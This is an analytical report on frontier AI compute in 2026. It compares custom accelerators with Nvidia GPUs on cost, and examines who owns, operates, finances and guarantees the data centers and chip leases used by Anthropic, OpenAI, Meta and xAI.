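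Amazon's Trainium also supports frontier work, mainly Anthropic's. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, or about 900,000 H100e. Trainium3 began shipping at the start of 2026. That spring, Amazon said customers had reserved nearly all of it and much of Trainium4, which was about 18 months from general availability. Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from several companies, runs most of its inference on Trainium.

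Amazon's chip revenue figures are a poor guide to the size of its Trainium business. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reports an annual rate of more than $25 billion, but this covers all of Amazon's custom chips, including its general-purpose Graviton processors.

Meta designed the early versions of its MTIA chip (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) for recommender systems, so it is further from frontier AI than the other custom chips. It is hard to say how many MTIA chips Meta uses, since Epoch AI's estimates cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not MTIA or Microsoft's Maia. Among the chips Epoch AI does count, Nvidia's provided most of Meta's compute.

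Microsoft uses its Maia 200 chip to run Microsoft 365 Copilot, OpenAI's models and its own models. In October 2026 it announced the Maia 300, which it plans to deploy from 2027, mainly for inference. Nellis and Cherney report in *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* that it could deploy more than a million in 2027. Other reporting said Microsoft had discussed capacity with TSMC for more than 300,000 chips to be delivered that year. A Microsoft manager said such figures "don't reflect the scale of our program," according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip*.

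A rack of 96 Maia 300s uses about 167 kilowatts, or 1.74 kilowatts per chip, so 300,000 chips would draw about half a gigawatt. Microsoft has promised "multi-gigawatt deployments" starting in 2027, and even 2 gigawatts would take about 1.15 million chips. Either Microsoft expects far more than 300,000 chips, or the larger deployments will take several years.

OpenAI's custom AI chip, Jalapeño, was still in the laboratory when the company unveiled it in June 2026. Engineering samples were running one of OpenAI's coding models, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI & Broadcom unveil 'Jalapeno', their custom AI chip for LLMs* gives the end of 2026 as the target for initial deployment. OpenAI took nine months to reach tape-out, when a finished design goes to the foundry, whereas two to three years is more usual. It aims to reach 10 gigawatts with Broadcom by 2029 over several generations of chips, the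 next of which is reportedly due in 2028.

| Chip | In use | Announced or planned | Main use | Who can buy or rent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and many more since | Rental through Oracle from 2027 | Frontier training and inference | Google Cloud customers; some outside buyers |
| Amazon Trainium | 1.4 million Trainium2 by early 2026; number of Trainium3 unclear | Trainium4, around late 2027 | Frontier training and inference | Amazon's cloud customers; possibly outside buyers from late 2027 |
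| Meta MTIA | Number unclear | Unclear | Recommendation, at least in early versions | Apparently only Meta |
| Microsoft Maia | Maia 200; number unclear | Maia 300 from 2027, potentially over 1 million | Inference | Mainly Microsoft; it has discussed supplying Anthropic |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Engineering samples in June 2026 | First deployment by the end of 2026; 10 GW by 2029 | Inference | OpenAI only |

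Among custom chips, only TPUs and Trainium have a record of supporting large-scale frontier training. OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia for training, and Microsoft runs most of its Copilot-related work on Nvidia hardware.

### How much cheaper are they?

The best-known cost estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), puts the total cost of ownership of Google's TPUv7 chip about 44% below that of Nvidia's GB200. Total cost of ownership includes the hardware and the cost of running it, spread over the hours the chip is in service.

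That 44% is Google's own saving. An outside customer also pays the supplier's profit margin, which reduces the saving to about 30% against the GB200 or 41% against the newer GB300, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic купит сотни тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Google TPU напрямую у Broadcom*, a Russian summary of SemiAnalysis' work.

A TPUv7 is also about 10% slower than a GB200 at peak. Dividing each cost by relative speed gives the saving per unit of peak compute:

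- for Google, 0.56 ÷ 0.90 = 0.62, a saving of about 38%;
- for an outside customer, 0.70 ÷ 0.90 = 0.78, a saving of about 22%.

Real workloads could favor the TPU more than this. SemiAnalysis argues that Nvidia and AMD overstate their chips' peak speeds, and that Nvidia's Blackwell generation reached only about 70% of its rated speed even in artificial tests.

Most of the saving appears to come from lower supplier margins. Broadcom makes a profit on each TPU, but Nvidia makes a profit on the whole system, including the processors, switches, network cards and cables around its GPUs.

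Anthropic's first TPU lease gives a rough idea of how much more outsiders pay for TPUs than Google does. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's full cost at about $1.03 per TPUv7-hour. Anthropic's rent of $7.2 billion a year for 875,000 chips comes to about $0.94 per chip-hour, excluding electricity and the building. If these chips are TPUv7s, Anthropic pays nearly as much for the equipment alone as Google pays for everything. The comparison is imprecise because Google may spread the cost of its chips over more than five years.

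SemiAnalysis later ran inference tests and found that TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. In one test, which used 8-bit arithmetic and produced 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on TPUv7, 18% less than on the B200 ($0.222) and 34% less than on the B300 ($0.276). These results are stronger evidence than peak speeds, but they depend on SemiAnalysis' cost model and cover only inference.

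XPU.pub points out two limits to such comparisons. TPUv7 needs about as much power as Blackwell, so it has no obvious advantage where electricity is the scarce resource. Tests that use 8-bit arithmetic also leave out Blackwell's ability to use 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster and accurate enough for some models.

Andrew Giudici, a credit analyst at the ratings agency KBRA, told Fortune that TPUs would be harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies use them, UA.News reports. An owner that expects to lose more when a tenant leaves will charge more rent. SemiAnalysis has accused Google of making "disingenuous claims" about chip performance in the past.

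The evidence for the other chips is weaker, because it comes from the companies that make or sell them. Amazon claims Trainium2 has about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, which would make the same work about 23% cheaper. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said early samples of Jalapeño cut inference costs by about half compared with a typical GPU. Microsoft expects 40% more output per megawatt from the Maia 300 than from "leading GPU-based systems," which it didn't name.

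A developer can also save money without switching chips. The Decoder relayed an estimate that the existence of TPUs had saved OpenAI about 30% on Nvidia hardware, since Nvidia had to offer better terms to keep it as a customer.

### TPUs outside Google's data centers

For years, customers could only rent TPUs in Google's cloud. That began to change in late 2025, when Anthropic ordered complete racks of TPUv7s from Broadcom. Google itself started selling TPUs for customers' own sites in 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). By October, Meta was serving AI models in production on TPUs, apparently in its own data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*).

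Oracle plans to rent out eighth-generation TPUs from 2027, which would make it the first hyperscaler other than Google to offer TPUs. Oracle says it will provide the power, cooling and data center networking. Parekh summarizes reports in The Information that Oracle is buying the chips for large customers it shares with Google, and that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs. ServerNews' *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU* (2026) notes that Google is also working with the investment firm Blackstone on a separate American cloud that will rent out TPUs.

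Alphabet said TPU system sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud growth in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no figure. No chips are in service yet under the Oracle and Blackstone plans.

These deals separate the design of a chip from its ownership and operation. A TPU can now end up in any of the following positions:

| Where the TPU is | Who has title | Who runs the machines | Who uses the compute |
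|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data center, used for Gemini | Google | Google | Google DeepMind |
| Google's data center, rented out | Google | Google | Anthropic and other cloud customers |
| Landlord's building, leased through Broadcom | Separate equipment company | Probably Anthropic, with help from Fluidstack | Anthropic |
| Meta's data center | Unclear | Probably Meta | Meta |
| Oracle's cloud, from 2027 | Oracle | Oracle | Large customers shared with Google |

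Anthropic's leased TPUs, such as those planned for River Bend, involve the most companies. According to SemiAnalysis, Fluidstack's staff would install the hardware for the TPUs Anthropic buys directly, lay the cables, test the machines and maintain them remotely. If the same applies at River Bend, Anthropic would control what runs on the chips, but other companies would design, own and physically maintain them.

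OpenAI's chip could produce almost the reverse arrangement, in which OpenAI designs the chips but Microsoft might still operate the data center. Broadcom says it will enable gigawatt-scale deployments of OpenAI's accelerators "with Microsoft and other partners."

Former bitcoin miners appear so often in these deals partly because many neoclouds have reasons to avoid TPUs. SemiAnalysis notes that Nvidia is an investor in CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and Nscale, among others, and that hosting a competitor's chips could endanger their supply of Nvidia's newest systems. Google has also been slow to make deals, and SemiAnalysis reports that negotiating a master services agreement with it can take up to three years.

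### Less dependence, or different dependence?

Custom chips have weakened Nvidia's bargaining position, but most of their users still buy or rent large numbers of its GPUs. Oracle announced its TPU plans on the same day it agreed to expand its use of Nvidia's newest servers to "multi-gigawatt scale" (Nellis, *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. The research firm Omdia expects custom chips to outsell GPUs in units as soon as 2028, but chips differ widely in speed and price.

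Broadcom has gained much of the influence that Nvidia has lost. It works on chips for Google, OpenAI and Meta, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. It also leases chips to Anthropic and may lend it up to $42 billion. Anthropic warned investors that these combined roles create "potential conflicts of interest" and that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could limit Anthropic's access to compute, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*.

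Broadcom, in turn, relies heavily on Anthropic. It expects to sell 32 gigawatts of chips through early 2028, and The Daily Upside attributes about half of that to Anthropic. That would be about 16 gigawatts, several times the roughly 4.5 gigawatts in Anthropic's known Broadcom leases, so the estimate must include chips that reach Anthropic in other ways or that Anthropic has not yet ordered.

All of these companies still depend on TSMC. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that every maker of advanced chips uses the same manufacturer, which can produce only a limited number each year and gives each company an allocation. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, named TSMC's capacity as one of the main obstacles to growth. Having its own design helps a company because it can negotiate its own allocation instead of waiting for Nvidia to share out GPUs, but the design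 doesn't increase TSMC's total output. A disruption at TSMC would affect Nvidia's customers and TPU users together. Because production is so concentrated, regulators could also use chip manufacturing as a checkpoint.

Memory is another shared constraint. Each Maia 300 uses eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Announces Next-Generation Custom AI Chip Maia 300 For AI Inference* (2026). Nvidia's accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, so a cloud company that replaces GPUs with its own chips still competes with Nvidia for memory supply.

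A custom chip can make it harder for a developer that rents compute to leave its cloud company. Many providers offer Nvidia's GPUs, but Trainium is still available only from Amazon. Engineers who adapt a model to Trainium have to change that work before they can use it on another cloud. Anthropic limits this risk by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, although it then has to maintain software for all four.

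Amazon's plan to sell Trainium outside its cloud from late 2027 would loosen this tie, but it is only a stated intention, with no published prices or way to order. Jassy said that selling a chip brings in revenue at once, while keeping it in Amazon's cloud earns more over its five or six years of use there. He expects Amazon to reconsider the balance probably every year, so developers that want to run Trainium in their own buildings would depend on how many chips Amazon chose to sell.

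## Who owns data centers financed through joint ventures and leasing vehicles?

Outside investors own most of the buildings and chips that frontier developers finance through joint ventures and leasing vehicles. The developer usually shapes the design, uses all the computing capacity and pays rent that covers most of the cost, but it may own only a small stake in the assets, or none. A guarantor, often a company that sells the developer its chips, bears much of the risk.

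### How a leasing vehicle works

A special-purpose vehicle has no business except to hold particular assets and the debt that paid for them. A chip lease typically works like this:

1. An investment firm creates the vehicle and contributes a little money as equity, which makes it the owner.
2. The developer signs a lease and promises to pay rent for a fixed number of years.
3. The vehicle borrows the rest of the purchase price by selling notes, a kind of bond, to banks, insurers and other lenders.
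4. The vehicle buys the chips, and the supplier delivers them to a data center.
5. The developer pays rent, which the vehicle uses to pay interest and repay the notes.

A vehicle that owns a building works much the same way, except that rent starts only after construction and the debt usually lasts longer.

Lenders normally have a claim on the vehicle's assets and rent, but not on the investment firm's other money. The developer owes rent, not the debt itself. Lenders therefore consider both the developer's credit and how much the assets would sell for if the developer stopped paying.

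### Why a guarantee lowers the interest rate

Suppose lenders see a 5% chance each year that a developer will stop paying, and expect to lose 40% of their money if it does. Their expected loss is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2% a year, so they will charge at least two percentage points more than they would for a safe loan.

With a guarantee, lenders lose money only if the guarantor also fails to pay. If the guarantor has a 10% chance of failing to pay when the developer defaults, the expected loss falls to 0.2% a year, and most of the extra interest disappears.

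The 10% in this example is the guarantor's chance of failing after the developer has failed. For a chip maker, that could be much higher than its chance of failing in an ordinary year, because it would have just lost a major customer.

### The $35 billion loan for Anthropic's chips

In June 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced a platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of compute through 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first deal was the $35 billion vehicle that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic.

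The vehicle sold three classes of notes, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. Atlas SP, Apollo's structured-finance business, provided the equity. The last column below gives a full year's interest if the vehicle has borrowed the whole amount and repaid nothing.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Yes | About $0.3 billion if Treasuries yield 4% |
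| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | $1.38 billion |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | $0.38 billion |
| Atlas SP's equity | $0.8 billion | None | No | None |

Banks bought the A1 notes. The buyers of the A2 notes included Athene, an insurer that Apollo owns, so Apollo's businesses both own the vehicle and lend to it.

The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes. On $24 billion, that difference would come to $660 million a year. It overstates the value of Broadcom's support, because the B lenders also stand behind the A1 and A2 lenders in the queue for repayment. The Paypers, relaying the Financial Times, reports that buyers of the B notes also got a discount of one or two cents on the dollar, which pushes their return above 8.5%. (董 has the notes selling at full price.)

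Some investors turned the deal down because the vehicle borrows in stages as it needs the money, and lenders earn less while they wait.

Anthropic's reported rent of $7.2 billion a year looks low for a $34.5 billion loan. Repaying that loan in equal monthly installments over five years, at an average rate of about 6%, would take roughly $8 billion a year. On the same terms, the reported rent would repay about $31 billion. The vehicle may not be expected to borrow the full amount, or the press figure may leave out part of the rent.

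Atlas SP is in effect the vehicle's owner, although it supplied only about 2% of the money. The vehicle has title to the chips, but Anthropic's option to buy them for $95 at the end of the lease makes their legal ownership less certain. American commercial law generally treats a lease as a secured loan if the user can't cancel it and can buy the goods at the end for a token price. If Anthropic's lease meets both conditions, a court could decide that Anthropic owns the chips and that the vehicle has only a lender's claim on them.

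### What happens to the chips if Anthropic stops paying?

If Anthropic misses its rent for long enough, the vehicle sells the chips to repay its lenders. Broadcom covers any remaining shortfall on the A1 and A2 notes.

For example, suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle still owes $25 billion on those notes, and the chips sell for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders receive the $15 billion, plus $10 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders and Atlas SP receive nothing.

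Broadcom's accounts support the broader version of its promise over the narrower one described in The Paypers, under which Broadcom covers only missed interest. In its quarterly report, Broadcom (2026) disclosed a backstop for a customer's lease obligations over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. Five years of interest on the A1 and A2 notes would be less than $9 billion, so the promise must also cover most of the debt.

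Broadcom's exposure grows as the chips arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays. Its maximum exposure is slightly below the $30 billion of notes it supports, probably because Anthropic will have made some payments before the last chips are in place.

Broadcom can also take over the lease instead of letting the chips go to a buyer. It would then pay the rent and look for another user. Google would be an obvious candidate because it designed the chips and already has the software and staff to run them. Broadcom's support is therefore more useful than the same promise from a bank, which would know little about finding another user for 875,000 TPUs.

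Paying out $29 billion would be difficult for Broadcom but probably not ruinous. It had $19.6 billion in cash in May 2026, and its operations had brought in $10.5 billion over the previous quarter. However, much of its recent growth comes from custom accelerators, and Anthropic is one of the main customers for them, so Broadcom would have to honor the guarantee just as its sales were falling.

Broadcom takes this risk because the vehicle helps it sell chips. It originally held the agreements to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic, and it arranged for the investors to take over those agreements. The investors therefore pay for hardware that Broadcom might otherwise have had to finance. Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026) points out that a supplier in this position also carries its customer's credit risk.

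### Google's guarantees for the buildings

The buildings that will hold Anthropic's leased TPUs have different owners, lenders and guarantors from the chips. The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic*, which carries a Bloomberg report (the $45 billion is in Singapore dollars), lists five sites:

- Lake Mariner, New York, and Abernathy, Texas, both developed by TeraWulf;
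- a site near Colorado City, Texas, developed by Cipher Digital;
- St. Francisville, Louisiana, which is Hut 8's River Bend campus;
- Sullivan County, Indiana, developed by a joint venture between Next Frontier and Fluidstack.

These companies raised more than $15 billion in bonds to pay for construction. Fluidstack has signed a lease at every site, and Google has promised to repay the bondholders if Fluidstack defaults or goes bankrupt. The promise takes effect only when a data center is operating and Fluidstack's lease has begun, so it doesn't protect bondholders if a site is never finished.

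Fluidstack can hardly pay for five large data centers unless Anthropic pays Fluidstack, so Google's main risk is that Anthropic won't pay, even though Fluidstack is the tenant. In July, Google's exposure to Anthropic reportedly became direct. MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) describes a planned $15 billion bank loan to Nexus Data Centers, a Texas company, with Google guaranteeing Anthropic's own lease.

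Google's guarantees for other companies' data center leases grew from $6.5 billion in September 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*) to $48.0 billion by the end of September 2026, when Google had promised another $27.7 billion (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). Dina explains the guarantees as a way for Google to sell TPUs.

Longport relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that when the guarantees totaled $43.8 billion, they covered about ten projects with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is roughly $18 billion per gigawatt. None of the guarantees had taken effect, because the projects weren't finished.

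In return for its guarantees, Google gets chip sales and some rights over the leases. Alphabet (2026) disclosed in its second-quarter report that if a tenant defaults, it can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the space. In some circumstances, it can also end a guarantee early by making a single payment.

If Anthropic defaulted, Google could therefore become the tenant of data centers built for Anthropic, with Broadcom in charge of the chip lease. Google is Anthropic's shareholder and supplier, but it is also a competitor that has been short of capacity, so it might lose less from a default than an ordinary guarantor would.

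### Hyperion: a landlord that depends on its tenant

In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture to finance the buildings at Hyperion, its largest planned campus, in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20% (Meta, 2025). They agreed to split about $27 billion in development costs in the same proportions.

Meta contributed the land and the unfinished construction to its joint venture with Blue Owl. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion of that to Meta. Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling bonds to PIMCO and other investors.

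The $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but apparently not the chips. Bisnow reports that the campus will initially have 2 gigawatts of computing. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that Jacobs used for a fully equipped site, the campus would cost about $100 billion. If Meta buys the computing equipment, it will own most of the site's value but only a fifth of the buildings.

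Meta's leases initially run for four years, with options to extend. Bisnow notes that leases this large usually last at least 10 years. A landlord that owns 80% of a $27 billion campus would normally worry about losing its only tenant after four years, so Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has fallen in value, Meta may have to pay the venture part of the difference, up to a cap.

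Meta can therefore stop paying rent after four years, but it would still bear some of the risk. How much depends on the cap, which Meta did not include in its announcement.

S&P rated the bonds A+ because of Meta's backing, but they yielded 6.58% when investors bought them, according to Fortune (2025). That was closer to the yield on much riskier "junk" bonds. Investors may have wanted extra interest because the guarantee is limited and the structure was unfamiliar. 董 reports that the guarantee let the bonds trade at similar levels to Meta's own debt, which may describe the market after the sale.

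Meta is managing the construction and will manage the property, so its landlord will depend on it to run the building. Longport reports that Meta has since announced another joint venture, with the investment firm BlackRock, for a 1-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas.

### Colossus 2 and Theseus

xAI used a chip-leasing vehicle for part of Colossus 2. Outside investors hold the leased chips through the vehicle, and SpaceX runs them.

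The arrangement became more complicated when SpaceX began renting out capacity at Colossus 2. The investors lease chips to SpaceX, which may use some of them to serve Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's payments would help SpaceX pay the rent it owes the investors.

Theseus Infrastructure, a venture Macquarie announced in August 2026, goes furthest in separating ownership from use. Macquarie's funds and GIC will provide most of the equity for each project, and Theseus will develop and operate the sites. Anthropic will pay rent under long-term agreements and cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that the sites cause.

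The three companies gave no locations, capacity, cost or timetable, as Dina noted in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (2026), and they didn't mention a guarantor. Without one, lenders would have to rely on Anthropic's own credit. If a project borrowed cheaply on those terms, that would be good evidence that Anthropic no longer needs a stronger company to guarantee its debt.

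### Are these "developer-controlled joint ventures"?

The table compares the five arrangements. "Operator" again means the company that runs the machines.

| Arrangement | Legal owner | Operator | Tenant | Guarantor | Who can remove the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first TPU lease | Vehicle; Atlas SP holds the equity | Probably Anthropic, with help from Fluidstack | Anthropic | Broadcom, for the A1 and A2 notes | The vehicle, after missed rent; Broadcom can take over the lease |
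| Buildings for those TPUs | TeraWulf, Cipher, Hut 8 and the Indiana venture | Probably Anthropic, with help from Fluidstack | Fluidstack | Google | Presumably the landlord, after a default; Google can take over the lease |
| Hyperion | Joint venture: 80% Blue Owl's funds, 20% Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta, up to a cap | Presumably the venture, after a default |
| Colossus 2 chip vehicle | Vehicle with outside investors | SpaceX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Unclear | Presumably the vehicle, after a default |
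| Theseus | Macquarie's funds and GIC | Unclear; Theseus operates the data centers | Anthropic | None announced | Presumably Theseus, after a default |

Only Hyperion fits the description "developer-controlled joint venture" reasonably well. Meta manages the construction and will use the entire campus, but it owns only a minority stake in the venture, and Blue Owl's funds probably have a say in major decisions such as a sale.

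Anthropic apparently has no equity in Theseus or in the vehicle that owns the TPUs it uses, so neither is a joint venture for Anthropic. Its contracts let it control how both are used, but only while it meets their terms. The same is true of OpenAI in Milam County, where it controls the design of a campus that SB Energy will own. The word "developer" is also confusing here because it can mean companies that develop buildings, such as Hut 8 and TeraWulf.

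These data centers are more accurately described as investor-owned and developer-used. While the developer pays its rent, it can decide which models to train and when. If it stops paying, control passes to the owners, lenders and guarantors, who can sell the chips or bring in another tenant. Control may change again when the lease ends. Anthropic can take title to its TPUs for almost nothing, while Meta can move out of Hyperion, in which case the owners keep the empty campus and receive a capped payment.

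Under accounting rules, a company controls another entity, and must include it in its accounts, if it directs the activities that matter most to that entity's financial results and has a significant share of the gains or losses. Running the machines or choosing the workloads doesn't settle whether a company meets this test. Alphabet concluded that it doesn't direct those activities at the data center companies it guarantees, so it leaves their assets and debts off its balance sheet.

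### What company accounts reveal

A tenant adds a lease to its balance sheet when the lease begins. That can be years after signing because, according to BTW Media, a company may commit to a building long before it is ready to use. Until the lease begins, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts.

Meta's commitments under leases that have not yet begun are now much larger than its ordinary debt. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to Meta's accounts, lists $182.9 billion of these leases at the end of March 2026, covering data centers, space in other companies' buildings and some network equipment. By the end of June the total was $279.0 billion, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*, while Meta's debt was $83.7 billion. Meta signed about $68 billion of additional leases in July.

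Future rent isn't directly comparable to debt, because a dollar of rent due in 2045 costs less today than a dollar borrowed now. Accountants therefore discount the future payments when a lease begins. Alphabet owed $21.3 billion in rent on its existing operating leases in June 2026 but recorded a liability of $18.0 billion. Meta's future leases run for up to 30 years, so the discount will be larger.

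Hyperion's short leases also reduce the liability that Meta reports on its balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, a tenant counts rent for an optional extension only if it is reasonably certain to extend. If Meta isn't reasonably certain to do so, it will record only four years of rent for a campus that it may occupy for decades. Under a residual value guarantee, a tenant likewise counts only the amount it will probably have to pay.

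At the end of June, Alphabet had $85.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun, about four times the lease liabilities on its balance sheet. It had also guaranteed other companies' rent. Those guarantees could have cost it as much as $43.8 billion, but it recorded a liability of only $815 million for them, less than 2% of the maximum.

Both figures are correct. The larger, $43.8 billion, is what Alphabet would pay if every tenant defaulted and it recovered nothing. The smaller estimates the value of its guarantees, given the chance of default and how much Alphabet would recover. But that estimate is an average, which can mislead when the risks are connected. If Anthropic failed, Fluidstack could default at several sites at once, and Alphabet could owe a large part of the $43.8 billion.

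By the end of September, Alphabet's possible obligations of this kind came to about $98.5 billion, according to El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*. The total matches the sum of four items:

- $48.0 billion of signed guarantees for data center rent;
- $27.7 billion of further rent guarantees that Alphabet has promised;
- $16.2 billion of guarantees for partners' purchases of electrical equipment;
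- $6.6 billion that Alphabet might have to spend buying back TPU systems from customers.

The buybacks work much like a residual value guarantee, since some customers can return their chips at a price fixed in advance.

Alphabet also supports one of its large cloud customers, Crux AI, which it created with Blackstone. Alphabet has a minority stake in the company and has promised up to $10 billion in guarantees for Crux's data centers and energy. Crux accounts for $16.8 billion of Google Cloud's contracted future sales and for more than a third of their increase in the third quarter.

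Notes to financial statements rarely identify the companies or sites involved. Broadcom disclosed its $29 billion backstop without naming Anthropic, Apollo or Blackstone, referring only to "an investor partner" and a customer. Readers can identify the deal because the date, five-year term and type of chip match press reports. Meta reports a single total for its future leases, without separating whole buildings it will run from space at someone else's site.

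Calling a contract a lease doesn't reliably show who operates the machines. In June 2026, Alphabet signed a short-term lease that starts in the third quarter and includes a non-cancelable commitment of about $5.8 billion. The date and amount fit Google's contract with SpaceX, which would cost about $5.5 billion if Google left at the first opportunity. If the two are the same deal, Alphabet is reporting cloud capacity run by SpaceX as a lease, and the commitment in its accounts is less than a fifth of the $30 billion that Google would pay over the full term.

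## Will frontier developers keep moving from renting to owning?

OpenAI and Anthropic will probably still rent most of their compute from cloud companies at the end of 2028, because a new campus takes years to get power and both companies have already promised cloud companies hundreds of billions of dollars. Direct leases are growing quickly, though, and at 2026 prices a developer can run its own site for much less than it would pay in rent.

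### Why developers want more control

Price is the clearest reason for developers to keep moving from renting to owning. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of it on expensive rented capacity such as SpaceX's, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Greek news site OT.gr. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames this spending for turning a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a loss in the third.

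Anthropic told investors that its direct program will make up a growing share of its compute investments and bring "long-term economic advantages," according to Forlini. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to start reducing its SpaceX capacity in the second half of 2027, according to an investor who heard about the bank's model. Goldman is leading Anthropic's share offering and has an interest in its success.

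Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, said in September that finding enough compute was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Amazon and Microsoft have more orders than they can fill, while neoclouds and former bitcoin miners already have land and power and can often deliver sooner. Anthropic also buys cooling systems and other equipment in advance so that data center operators can install its chips faster.

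OpenAI has put more emphasis on data center design. Tom's Hardware reports that when OpenAI agreed to design the Milam County campus, its president, Greg Brockman, cited its "deep domain expertise in data center engineering." In July 2026, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was reviving its effort to take more control of its data centers, according to Mint. Uday Ruddarraju, who used to run infrastructure at xAI, has since taken charge of OpenAI's compute and data center units (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*). Katti, who had spoken for the Georgia project, gave up his role and became an adviser.

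But a developer can influence a data center's design without owning it. Anthropic helps design data centers that other companies will build and operate. Fluidstack objected to some of Anthropic's designs because power fluctuations could have cut off the electricity and damaged equipment, and the two companies had to find a solution.

Security and secrecy are further reasons to own compute, though the evidence for them is thinner. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could learn about its business from the compute it buys. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected security concerns to discourage a leading developer from moving its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to more locations. Running its own machines would help a developer control who can reach the weights. But a direct lease could give much of the same protection,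 depending on how much access the landlord's and contractors' staff have.

### Why they still rent

Lenders trusted Oracle's credit more than OpenAI's, which is why OpenAI became Oracle's customer in 2025 instead of building its own sites. Renting was also faster. Anthropic began paying for capacity at Colossus in the same month it announced the deal. OpenAI announced its Georgia campus in July 2026 but won't receive power there until 2028.

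Both companies also have trouble predicting how much compute they will need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company faced a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that it was hard not to make a mistake. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately warned that the company might be unable to pay for future compute contracts if its revenue didn't grow fast enough.

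Renting reduces this risk only if the customer can leave. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then expected to spend over a decade was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The more flexible capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX costs far more.

Owners also risk their chips losing value. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so a developer that buys chips today may soon compete with rivals whose newer chips do the same work for less.

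### What would a 1-gigawatt site cost?

Jacobs used an estimate that a fully equipped site with 1 gigawatt of IT power costs about $50 billion. Roughly $10 billion of that pays for the building and its power connection, and the remaining $40 billion pays for chips and other computing equipment. The five data centers for Anthropic's leased TPUs support the $10 billion figure, since Epoch AI counts $15.2 billion of debt for their 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt.

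To convert these sums into yearly costs, suppose that the developer borrows the money and repays it in equal installments over the life of each asset. A loan of *C* at interest rate *r* over *n* years costs:

*C* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) per year

The other inputs are:

- **Interest on chips:** 6%, about the average for Anthropic's first TPU vehicle.
- **Interest on the building:** 7%, between the 6.2% that Hut 8 pays at River Bend and the 7.75% on TeraWulf's debt at Lake Mariner.
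- **Building life:** 20 years, the length of the Lake Mariner lease if Fluidstack uses both of its extensions.
- **Chip life:** six years or three. Amazon's chief executive gave five or six years for Trainium, while Dean assumes about four for AI chips in general.
- **Electricity:** $80 per megawatt-hour, which is an assumption because prices vary widely between contracts. The site draws 1.4 gigawatts including cooling, the middle of Epoch AI's range for overheads.

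The best match for the rental price is a three-year contract for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cost $3.30 to $3.96 per chip-hour in August 2025, according to surveys cited by Epoch AI. A gigawatt can power about 478,000 GB200s, so renting that many at those prices costs $13.8 billion to $16.6 billion a year. Rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, which brings the range to $18.0 billion to $21.6 billion.

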